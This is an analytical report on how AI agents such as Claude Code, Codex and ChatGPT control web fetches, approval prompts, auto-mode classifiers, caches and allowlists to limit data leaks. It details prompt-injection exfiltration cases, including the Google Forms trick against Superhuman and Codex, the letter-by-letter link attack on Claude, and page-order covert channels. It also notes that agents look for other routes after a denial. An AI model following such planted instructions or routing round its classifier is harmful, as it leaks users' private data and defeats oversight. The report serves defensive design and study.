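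### A file read that sends credentials

In every mode, Claude Code runs some shell commands without asking because they only read, such as `ls`, which lists files, `cat`, which prints them, and `grep`, which searches them. Users can't edit this built-in list, but they can add a rule that requires a prompt for any command on it. Anthropic doesn't name curl or other programs that fetch web pages among these commands.

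On Windows, even `cat` can contact another computer, because a file path can name one, as in `\\server\share\file`. When a program opens such a path, Windows contacts the named computer and may try to log the user in, which can send the user's Windows credentials to whoever controls that computer. The command changes nothing on either machine, and the user might see only an error message about a missing file.

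Claude Code therefore asks before it runs a read-only command on a Windows network path. Its file-reading tools ask too, and on macOS and Linux they also ask about paths under `/net`, which can reach another computer. Anthropic made this prompt unusually hard to turn off. In recent versions, it still appears when a rule allows all file reads, and in auto mode the question still goes to the user. Someone who needs files from a shared drive can avoid the prompt by first giving the drive a local path, so a person has chosen the other computer.

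Anthropic thus treats opening a network path more strictly than fetching a web page, which a classifier can approve in auto mode. The stricter treatment makes sense because Windows can attach the user's credentials itself, which may expose them regardless of what the model writes. A web fetch leaks private data mainly when the model puts it in the address, and most fetches carry none. Still, Anthropic recognised in the case of network paths that a read can disclose something just by contacting a host, and that an allowlist of read-only commands needs an exception for such reads.

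A few other exceptions to the read-only list also have little to do with changing files. The command `ps`, which lists running programs, causes a prompt if it might print environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. Read-only forms of `docker`, a program that manages containers, also cause a prompt if they point at a Docker service other than the usual one.

### Claude Code in auto mode

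According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, by November 2026 Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor. In auto mode, a classifier (a second language model) reviews calls before they run and replaces the user's decision at most prompts. Many users will therefore never see the prompt that Manual mode shows before a fetch. Organisations with the US health data configuration still start in Manual mode, as do scripts that run Claude Code without a person present. In those scripts, a call that needs approval fails unless the developer has allowed it in advance.

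In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's engineers describe three tiers:

| Tier | What it includes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that "can't modify state", such as file reads, text search and code navigation, plus anything the user's rules allow | Runs without review |
| 2 | File edits inside the project | Runs without review, because the user can check the edits in version control |
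| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web fetches and connected services | Goes to the classifier |

A web fetch can't modify state either, so it fits Anthropic's description of tier 1. Anthropic instead puts it in tier 3, which it reserves for actions with "real downside potential". Tier 3 is the better place for it, but the description of tier 1 doesn't explain why. An engineer who built another agent from that description could put a fetch tool in tier 1 in good faith. Outreach's documentation similarly defines read-only tools as safe to auto-approve.

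WebSearch probably goes to the classifier as well, because it needs permission in Manual mode and the searches Anthropic lists in tier 1 are searches of text and file names. A web query is riskier than those searches because it leaves the user's machine, though it reaches only the search service.

By default, the classifier blocks "sending sensitive data to external endpoints" and allows "read-only HTTP requests". A GET request with an access key in its URL fits both descriptions. Anthropic's engineers say the classifier first checks whether a block rule applies, then whether an exception does, and then what the user authorised. Read literally, the exception for read-only requests could allow a request that leaks the key.

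Anthropic clearly doesn't intend that. Its engineers tell the classifier to judge an action by its real effect rather than its surface form, and their tests included credentials embedded in web addresses. But the classifier must then recognise when a GET request is not the harmless kind the exception is meant to cover. It sometimes fails, and its error rates matter more for fetches than their risk tier does.

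Other default rules deal with disclosure more directly. Since version 2.1.261, the classifier blocks messages that link to a public text-sharing or diagram service if the address contains the shared content, unless the user named that service. For Claude in Chrome, which lets the agent operate the user's browser, the classifier blocks actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to another site. It allows visits to addresses the user named and to trusted internal sites. These rules depend on where the data goes and who chose the destination, not on whether the action changes anything.

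The classifier also has little information about what the agent has read. When Claude Code sends it a request to review, it leaves out file reads, searches and the results of earlier tool calls, which stops a planted instruction on a web page or in a file from influencing the classifier directly. But suppose the agent reads a confidential plan to buy a company called Fernleaf, then fetches an address containing "fernleaf-acquisition". The classifier can recognise an access key by its appearance, but it hasn't seen the plan that shows the company's name is a secret.

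That makes it hard for auto mode to keep a high-water mark. Claude Code does have one check on reading. The first time the agent uses a file tool outside the project folder in auto mode, it asks the user, who can allow all later reads of this kind. Reads inside the folder don't trigger this prompt, even if the folder contains a file of passwords.

### Codex and the web cache

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate controls for web search and general network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the agent has no network access by default. On the user's own machine, the operating system enforces a sandbox around the commands the agent runs. An approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user, for example before it leaves the sandbox or uses the network. A shell command that fetches a page is therefore in the same tier as other attempts to leave the sandbox.

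Codex has web search on by default, but it reads from a stored index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, as of June 2026, users can choose cached results, live results or no search. OpenAI explains the default by saying that the cache reduces exposure to instructions planted in live pages. It doesn't mention outgoing data, although reading stored copies also keeps site owners from seeing which pages the agent chooses.

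If a user gives Codex full access to the machine, web search switches to live results by default. The user may only have wanted fewer interruptions while the agent edits files, but the agent can now reach more private data and its searches fetch from the live web. A safer default would keep using cached results when the sandbox is off, and users can set this themselves with one line in the settings file.

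Vaughan (2026), in *Indexed Web Search*, describes a newer mode between the two, in which Codex gets fresh search results but can fetch only addresses that OpenAI's servers approve. He recommends it as the default for a developer working alone, with an added list of permitted domains for teams.

OpenAI's staff use Codex with tighter settings than the product requires. The configuration in *Running Codex safely* permits only cached search, lets Codex connect to expected destinations such as OpenAI's own domains, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. The settings in this excerpt restrict requests by destination, regardless of whether they read or write.

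Codex also runs on OpenAI's servers, where the agent has no internet access unless the user turns it on. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists theft of code or secrets among the risks of doing so, and advises users to allow only the domains and HTTP methods they need. If a user permits only GET, the agent can't upload a file in a POST request, but it can still put 6,000 bytes of the file in a URL it requests, so the limit on domains provides most of the protection against leaks.

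### ChatGPT's labels

OpenAI labels a few features of ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser "Elevated Risk". It introduced the label in February 2026 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), which uses network access in Codex as its example. The settings screen for that feature shows developers the label beside an explanation of what changes and what could go wrong. OpenAI's example of a reason to turn on network access is looking up documentation, which only involves reading. The label therefore applies to network access even when the agent changes nothing on the web.

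The label doesn't block anything, and people see it only once, when they turn on a feature. It doesn't alert them when a particular fetch two weeks later contains a customer's name. OpenAI says it will remove the label from a feature once security has improved enough for general use, so a missing label may mean either that OpenAI considers the feature safe or that it never labeled the feature.

Outside Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT checks each address against those an independent crawler has found. Whether it fetches a page silently depends on whether the model could have written something private into the address.

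### How Lockdown Mode ranks apps

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outside connections. It restricts browsing to stored pages and disables features such as Deep Research and agent mode, but doesn't affect network access in Codex. OpenAI first offered it to organisations, then began extending it to personal accounts in June 2026, and says that most users don't need it. Some organisations can also restrict their members to stored results without using Lockdown Mode, according to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*.

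Connected apps, such as a mail service or a company's document store, are harder to deal with because people need them for work. In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode leaves them available, and administrators choose which ones to allow. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gives them this ranking, as of December 2026:

| Action | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|
| Reading or writing in an untrusted app | High risk, not recommended |
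| Writing in a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | High risk, not recommended |
| Writing in a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium risk, higher than reading |
| Searching a source that administrators have indexed in advance | Medium risk, with fewer outgoing requests |
| Reading in a trusted app | Medium risk, lower than writing |

OpenAI first considers who runs the app. The operator of an untrusted app receives whatever the model puts in a request, so reading from the app can leak as much data as writing to it, and OpenAI advises against both. By the same logic, fetching a page from an unknown site would belong in the top risk level, and Lockdown Mode does prevent live fetches in ChatGPT.

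For trusted apps, OpenAI says reads are less likely to carry data out because they have no write side effects. This reasoning works here because the administrator has already decided to trust the operator, who sees the request. The remaining danger is that an attacker sees the result of a write, such as a comment the agent adds to a document the attacker can open, and a read produces no such result. Without that trust in the operator, the same reasoning mislabels fetch tools as low-risk.

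This reasoning fails if a trusted app passes the request on. For example, an administrator might approve a note-taking app whose read action can import any web page. Even if the app's company is honest and the action only reads, the page's owner receives the address the model chose. The administrator would need to check where each read action sends its arguments, which they can't tell from the app's reputation.

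OpenAI also warns that a read from a trusted app can supply the data for a leak, even if the data leaves through another channel. An administrator who lets the agent read mail has given it access to private data and should check more carefully what else the agent can contact. The table ranks single actions, not combinations, so the guidance leaves that judgement to the administrator, app by app.

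### The case for letting reads run

The argument for letting agents read pages without asking is strong, especially for web research. If one of the research agents that Jeong and colleagues tested asked for approval once for each of its 70 to 140 domains, and each answer took ten seconds, the user would spend 12 to 23 minutes on approvals for one question.

Prompts also become less useful when there are too many. Anthropic's engineers report that users accept 93% of prompts in Claude Code and that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turn prompts off completely with a flag that disables Claude Code's permission checks. If prompts before harmless fetches lead a user to set that flag, the user also loses the prompts before uploads and deletions. A product that let harmless fetches run without a prompt could well be safer overall.

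Many sessions also contain nothing worth leaking. If someone opens a new chat without memory or connected accounts and asks which vacuum cleaner is best for pet hair, the agent's fetches reveal only an interest in vacuum cleaners. Asking for approval before each page would protect nothing, because the user would have revealed the same interest by visiting the shops' websites.

This defence holds as long as the agent has no access to private data. It is not enough that the agent hasn't read any yet. If it can open the user's mailbox without asking, an instruction planted on a shop's page can make even the vacuum cleaner question risky.

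Few coding sessions meet the condition, because Claude Code reads project files without asking, and a project may hold access keys, customer records or unpublished code. It therefore makes sense for Claude Code and Codex to allow local reads and check network access instead. This also interrupts the user less often than asking before every file, since a coding agent might read hundreds of files in an afternoon and need only a few web pages.

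A research assistant, by contrast, opens dozens of pages and may need the user's mail only once a week, so it could browse freely and ask before opening the mailbox. After reading the mail, it would have to restrict its browsing for the rest of the session, because the user's permission to read the mail isn't permission to send it to the next site.

Silent fetches can also be reasonable in a session that contains secrets if the model didn't write any part of the address, as when the user pasted the link into the chat. They can also be reasonable if the page comes from a stored copy.

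The makers' documentation places fetches and searches as follows:

| Product and mode | Web fetch | Web search | Documentation date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks, except for built-in documentation sites and domains the user has allowed | Asks | September 2026 |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Classifier reviews it | Classifier probably reviews it | November 2026 |
| Claude Code, "don't ask" mode | Blocked if it would otherwise cause a prompt | Blocked unless allowed in advance | November 2026 |
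| Claude Code, all checks bypassed | Runs silently, unless the user has set a rule against it | Runs silently, unless the user has set a rule against it | November 2026 |
| Codex on the user's machine, default settings | Network access off; the approval policy determines when Codex asks | On, with stored results | June 2026 for search |
| Codex on the user's machine, full access | No sandbox in the way | On, with live results | June 2026 for search |
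| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode | Stored pages only | Stored results only, which may be missing or out of date | December 2026 |

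## What users see and approve before a fetch

When a product requires approval before a fetch, the user has to decide from what the dialog shows, usually in the middle of other work. To decide well, the user needs to know who will receive the request and whether it contains anything the recipient shouldn't have, but few dialogs show both.

### Domain, address or data

Suppose a user asks an agent that can read her mail to find a hotel, and the agent wants to open this made-up address:

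`https://www.fernleaf.example/rooms?ref=TWFyaWEgU2lsdmEsIDE0IE1pbGwgUm9hZA`

The string after `ref=` looks like a booking code, but it is the text "Maria Silva, 14 Mill Road" in Base64. The agent copied it from an email about a new employee. A dialog could describe this request in several ways:

| What the dialog shows | What the user reads | What she can judge |
|---|---|---|
| The domain | `www.fernleaf.example` | Whether she knows the site |
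| The full address | The line above | Whether anything in it looks odd |
| The data to be sent | "Maria Silva, 14 Mill Road", from an email | Whether the site should have it |

Showing the user the domain is enough only if they would trust that site with anything the agent has read. Showing the full address would reveal a leak in plain words, such as `?name=silva`, but legitimate sites also put codes in their addresses, and nobody can tell a booking code from an encoded home address by looking. The data being sent is the easiest to judge, but software first has to find it by decoding the address and comparing it with what the agent has read. This check would miss a leak conveyed by which of several fixed addresses the agent chooses to fetch.

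*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a new problem with consent dialogs, in addition to the old ones. The information a person needs to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. In this case, that information is in the email.

ChatGPT goes further than most products. OpenAI says that if ChatGPT can't match an address to a known public page, it either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". The dialog displays the address and warns that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation. The user can copy the link or open it, but has to inspect the address to find any data it would leak.

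According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), when ChatGPT detects that it would send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it either shows the user that information and asks her to confirm, or blocks the request. The same check covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI says these cases are rare because the model usually refuses the attacker's instruction, so users should see few confirmation dialogs.

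Claude Duet is an Anthropic agent that works on connected accounts while the user is away. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), its approval request shows the action, the destination and the content, including recipients. The article's examples are sensitive messages, payments and deletions. It doesn't mention page fetches, although a single URL can contain the text of several emails.

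### What "don't ask again" grants

Someone who chooses "don't ask again" in Claude Code's fetch prompt reads one address and approves every later one on that site. Anthropic says Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. A domain rule meets that standard only in the sense that the prompt names the domain. The prompt can't show the later addresses, because the model hasn't written them yet.

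Claude Code's permission rules can match many tool arguments, but not the `url` of a fetch, so users can't limit a rule to part of a site. Anyone who wants to allow only pages under `/docs/`, or to refuse addresses with a query string, has to write a hook, a small program that checks each call before it runs.

A saved domain rule also affects sandboxed shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox has its own list of permitted domains, and the rule adds the domain to that list. Claude Code then no longer asks about the host when a sandboxed curl command tries to contact it, though Manual mode may still ask about the command itself. Because curl can send POST requests, a user who meant to let the agent read a site's pages has also removed one obstacle to uploading files there.

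Some evidence suggests that people protect themselves less well when they decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some participants wrote a policy for an agent and others approved its actions as they came up. In an initial sample of 94 people, the policy writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions that went beyond what the user wanted). Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, so the estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of about 10 to 40 points, but the full sample gave a similar result.

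### A permitted site that served as a mailbox

A user who approves only well-known sites can still approve one that passes data to an attacker. The makers of Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had restricted where it could load images from. They used a Content Security Policy, a list of permitted sites that a web page gives the browser. The list included docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms.

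PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published in January 2026, describes an attack in which a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, and one unopened message contained a planted instruction. The assistant wrote the contents of other emails into the address of the attacker's Google Form, then put that address in its reply as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, because Google Forms accepts answers in the query string of a GET request. The attacker could then read the emails in the form's responses. In one test, a single reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

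The attacker needed only a form, not a server or domain. A check that used the HTTP method to detect changes would have missed this, because the request was a GET even though it made Google store a new response.

Superhuman's own policy permitted the fetch, so the user never saw a dialog. A dialog showing only the domain would have helped little, since most people would allow docs.google.com. Showing the full address might have helped, because it contained the text of the emails.

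PromptArmor reported the problem on a Friday night in December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday. PromptArmor also found that the assistant's web search could open any address, so an attacker could have sent the emails directly to their own server. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes the same Google Forms method in OpenAI's Codex. PromptArmor reported that vulnerability in April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

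Users can't tell from a host name who can read what the site receives. Forms are one way to collect data on a permitted site, and Willison has written about others. By default, Google's Antigravity let its browser visit webhook.site, where anyone can record incoming requests. Claude Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API, and PromptArmor got the agent to upload files there with the attacker's API key. Salesforce still permitted a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received sales leads in their server logs.

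### How closely people read prompts

Older research gives little reason to expect users to read approval prompts carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites studies in which few users paid attention to the permission screens for new apps, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. It also cites evidence that a warning's design strongly affects how well it works, so a better dialog could help.

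Approval rates in Claude Code fit this pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual requests, up from the 93% the company had reported before. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they do read some dialogs.

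Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

The August post also describes a controlled study. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the purpose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the answers with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands (the figures it didn't publish follow by subtraction):

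| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. A research agent that asked before every new domain could show its user more than 50 prompts while answering a single question.

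Anthropic was reporting on its own product, in a post explaining why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. They also judged commands, not web addresses. People would probably catch even fewer leaking fetches, because the hotel address looks like any other, while the danger in a clearly dangerous command is visible.

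*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an independent study, found that people who were asked to approve actions as they came up let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%), compared with 86% in Anthropic's study. The two studies used different actions, which may explain the difference. Even 40% is a poor result for a safeguard against data theft.

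*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions ran without a prompt, often because the user had tired of answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Similarly, a fetch prompt with an encoded address doesn't show the user what data the request might send.

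Refusing a fetch may not stop the data from leaking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route when a user denies a request, so an agent might try a second address containing the same data. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, so a product shouldn't treat it as a sign of trust.

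### A classifier in the user's place

Auto mode lets a classifier answer most of these prompts. Anthropic published its error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocks a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
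| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Allows an exfiltration attempt | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, it reasons through the case before deciding. This second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets through 57 in 1,000 exfiltration attempts instead of 18.

Those attempts, many of them disguised, included POST requests with sensitive data, code pushed to untrusted servers and credentials embedded in URLs. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for credentials in URLs, so the 5.7% is only a rough guide to how often the classifier would miss a GET request that leaks data.

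A false alarm from the classifier does less damage than it would with a human reviewer, because the agent usually finds another way on its next try. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user, who is then dealing with an agent that has repeatedly proposed actions the classifier refused.

The classifier has changed since March, and Anthropic says it now never approves data exfiltration, so a user who wants to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Apollo Research, a UK company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of those attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it protects.

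Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 planted-instruction scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With the checks off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so almost all of the protection came from the models rather than the classifier.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals data, because running such commands is a normal part of setting up a project.

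### What the classifier can know about an address

Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of hiding tool results from the classifier. If the agent names a job that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

The same limit should apply to web addresses, though Anthropic doesn't make that claim. The classifier can check whether the user typed an address, but it may be unable to distinguish a link the agent copied from a search result from an address the model composed, because it receives neither search results nor page contents. If the agent requests `https://docs.fernleaf.example/issues/48213`, the number might come from a link on the previous page or from a customer's account.

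Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the results, since posting a file of credentials to an outside address is wrong whatever prompted it. This argument is convincing for uploads, but less so for a request to a documentation page with five digits in its path, which could be leaked data. To be sure of stopping such a leak, the classifier would have to refuse every address the user hadn't typed, which would rule out most browsing.

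Ordinary software could fill this gap without exposing the classifier to hostile text. Claude Code handles every page and search result, so it could record the addresses they contain, check each new address against that record, and send the classifier only a yes or no.

### A prompt worth reading

For the hotel request, a useful prompt might look like this:

```
The agent wants to open a page at www.fernleaf.example.

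It would send:   Maria Silva, 14 Mill Road
Taken from:      an email, "New starter on Monday"

You did not ask for this site. You cannot take the data back.

[Don't send]   [Send once]
```

Software outside the model has to write the text users see before they approve a fetch. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to produce harmless-looking summaries that exploit reviewers' trust, and a model that follows a planted instruction could well write one. If a request contains a long code that the software can't decode or trace to a page, the software should block the request and let the agent look elsewhere, because the user can't decode the code either.

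The button is labeled "Send once" because the user has seen only this address. Approving a whole domain could be reasonable while the agent has no access to private data, provided that the approval ends as soon as the agent gains access.

The approval prompt must also appear before the software looks up the host name or displays anything that triggers a request. PromptArmor found that an attack on Notion's AI leaked a user's hiring data whether or not the user accepted the AI's proposed edit. The link previews that PromptArmor tested in messaging apps have the same problem.

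If harmless fetches run silently, the remaining prompts should be rare enough for people to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring for low-quality approvals and adding deliberate friction to keep reviewers engaged. A short delay before the "Send once" button works would hardly bother people if the dialog appeared once a week, but if it appeared 50 times a day, they would soon turn it off.

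## Which controls stop the message, and what still gets through

A user or classifier reviews a fetch after the model has written the request, and the review stops a leak only if the reviewer judges the request correctly. Other controls limit what the agent can send, so they work even if the model has obeyed a planted instruction and the user isn't watching. They remove different parts of the message, and whatever remains can still leak data.

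### Cached browsing

With cached browsing, the agent reads stored copies of pages, so no request reaches the live site. The site's owner doesn't learn the address, the choice of page or the time. The company that keeps the copies learns all of this, but it usually runs the agent too and already has the conversation.

How well a cache protects data depends on when the company made the copies. If a crawler stored a page before any agent needed it, the site's owner learns nothing when the agent reads it. If the software copies a page the first time an agent asks for it, the site receives that first request, which is enough to leak an access key. Anthropic's fetch tool also caches pages, but Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives speed and fewer repeated requests as the reasons, so developers shouldn't rely on that cache to hide what the agent opens.

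ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached content and blocks several other ways data could leave. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis in this mode, and users can't give network access to code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. ChatGPT may also stop retrieving images from the web. Memory and file uploads work as before, so the agent can still hold private data and read planted instructions.

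Willison (2026) welcomed this design because sending data out is the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict without making an agent far less useful. He also liked that fixed rules enforce the restriction, rather than a language model that an attacker could deceive. But he inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

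Lockdown Mode requires a signed-in account. Eligible users include those on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and on Business accounts they set up themselves. On these accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services and actions that write to connected apps when either conflicts with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators assign the mode to members through a role.

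Data can still leave OpenAI's network in this mode because administrators can leave connected apps on. OpenAI says it can't guarantee against data exfiltration, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. Codex's network access is another gap because the mode doesn't affect it.

Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat. They are most likely to do this when a page they need is missing from the cache, possibly in a chat that already contains the data they wanted to protect. An instruction planted in a cached page could then take effect, because the instruction is still in the model's context.

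The main drawback is old or missing information. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a case involving Anthropic's cache. Claude kept saying that Slack's documentation set a limit of 101 rows and 10,000 characters, while the live page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Changing the model and asking again didn't help, and the author concluded that the fetch tool was probably reading an old copy. A user who sees a link to the correct page has little reason to suspect that the information is out of date.

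### Addresses that already exist

Outside Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can send live requests, but OpenAI limits what the model can write in them. OpenAI's crawler finds public pages without access to anyone's conversations, accounts or personal data. Before ChatGPT fetches a page automatically, it checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If the crawler recorded the address before the conversation began, the model can't have added a line from the user's mail to it.

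A trusted-site list checks only the host, so it also allows URLs the model has just made up. If the user's list included `www.fernleaf.example`, the agent could put Maria Silva's home address in a URL on that site as a false booking code. OpenAI's check would block that request because the crawler would never have found the URL. It would also have blocked the Google Form URL in the Superhuman attack, although `docs.google.com` was on Superhuman's list.

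An exact-address rule also limits the damage from redirects. With a site list, the model can put private data in an address on a trusted site, and that site can forward the data to an attacker. With the exact-address rule, the trusted site may still forward the request, but the model can't add anything to it, so the attacker learns only that an agent opened that link.

OpenAI also argues that short site lists produce frequent warnings and that a large index of public pages should cause fewer. It claims only that the check prevents the agent from quietly leaking user data through the address. The page may still contain planted instructions, which the agent may follow in other ways.

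An agent can still leak data through its choice of which known addresses to visit. *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents* describes OpenAI's method and, according to Embrace The Red, acknowledges this weakness. Rehberger had described it in 2023. An attacker can assign a letter to each of several existing pages, so that the order in which the agent visits them spells a word. He points out that anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for the alphabet and the ten digits, and that an attacker could use thousands.

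When an agent chooses one of 36 pages to open, the choice carries about 5.2 bits, compared with up to 48,000 bits in an address the model writes itself. Rehberger suggests caching each page for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. With 36 pages and no repeats, the agent's visits could carry about 140 bits in total, a little over half of a 40-character access key. This limit would barely affect an attacker with thousands of pages.

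Rehberger calls OpenAI's check a significant improvement but worries that some OpenAI developers might not know about it or use it. The Google Forms attack on Codex suggests the worry was justified. PromptArmor reported that attack about three months after OpenAI described the check.

### Anthropic's rule and the July 2026 flaw

Anthropic's fetch tool for developers has a similar restriction, but it checks the conversation instead of an index. It opens only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, a result from one of the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch result, so it refuses addresses that Claude composes.

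This control stops the simplest attack, in which instructions on a page get the model to attach the user's data to an address. But it doesn't check who created a permitted address, or when. An attacker can put any links on a page, and fetching the page makes them all permitted. Willison (2025) noticed this when Anthropic released the tool that September. He had hoped that the software would allow only addresses from the user's prompts.

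In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that an attacker could exploit this in the Claude chat app. He built a website for a fake coffee shop that told Claude to spell out details about its user by following links, one letter at a time. Each page offered links for the next letter, so the rule permitted every address Claude opened, and the server log recorded the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these instructions only to visitors whose User-Agent header identified them as Claude. *The Read-Only Lie* (אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם) observes that the whole attack used only GET requests.

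Paul's site could create new links as Claude moved through it, without waiting for a crawler to find them. With one link for each of the 26 letters and another to mark the end of a word, each link Claude followed carried up to 4.75 bits. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid Paul no bounty. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetched.

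Anthropic may have made this change only in the chat app. In June 2026, its developer documentation still listed earlier fetch results among the permitted sources, as did the August 2026 Japanese version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, though a translation can lag behind. The rules now compare roughly as follows:

| Source of the address | ChatGPT | Claude chat since July 2026 | Anthropic's tool for developers |
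|---|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | Allowed in that chat, as Rehberger understands it | Allowed | Allowed |
| A search result | Allowed if the crawler has recorded it | Allowed | Allowed |
| A link on a page the agent fetched | Allowed if the crawler has recorded it | Refused | Allowed, according to the documentation |
| The model composed it | Refused or shown to the user, unless it matches a recorded address | Refused | Refused |

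The stricter rule makes browsing with Claude less convenient. If a manual's contents page links to the chapter the user needs, Claude can't follow the link and has to search for the chapter, which sends the query to the search provider. Because the model writes the query, it influences which addresses become permitted. The strictest version, which allows only addresses the user typed, would prevent this, but the agent could no longer do research.

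Developers can weaken the rule by accident. The tool refuses addresses that come from Anthropic's code execution and shell tools, presumably because the model could use those to print any address. It accepts addresses from the developer's own tools, so if one of them repeats text that the model gave it, an address the model composed could come back in a tool result and become permitted.

Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers can also limit the number of fetches, though Anthropic sets no limit by default. The tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, but an address within that limit can still hold several access keys.

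Some customers have an agreement under which Anthropic doesn't retain their data. The agreement doesn't bind site owners, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns these customers that site owners may still keep any parameters in the addresses Claude requests.

### Network allowlists

A network allowlist names the hosts an agent may contact, and software outside the model blocks the rest. If the list covers all the agent's traffic, it applies equally to a fetch tool, a shell command and a script the agent has written. Such a list stopped every leak in the eBay testbed.

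An allowlist controls only which hosts receive a request. The agent can still send anything to a permitted host, so the list offers no protection if an outsider can collect the data there. Willison (2026) recounts that the Claude Cowork upload with the attacker's key worked because Anthropic's API was on the default allowlist. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an earlier demonstration in which Rehberger used the same API to get data out of Claude's Code Interpreter, a tool that runs programs.

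In both cases the data went to a reputable company, but the attacker could retrieve it. A proxy that accepted only the user's key might have stopped the Cowork upload. An allowlist that checks host names can't distinguish the user's key from the attacker's, because requests with either key go to the same host.

Before adding a site to the list, an administrator should ask whether a stranger could receive data through it. That usually isn't possible through a company's own documentation site, but it often is through sites that host forms, files, comments or public projects, or that forward visitors to any address in a link. Coding agents need some of these sites because programmers download packages and share code there.

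Tools also differ in how they interpret an allowlist. In Anthropic's fetch tool for developers, an entry for `example.com` also covers its subdomains, while a permission rule for the same domain in Claude Code doesn't. An administrator who copies a list from Claude Code to the developer tool could therefore allow subdomains that the original list excluded. If a listed domain belongs to a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain, an attacker could control one of them.

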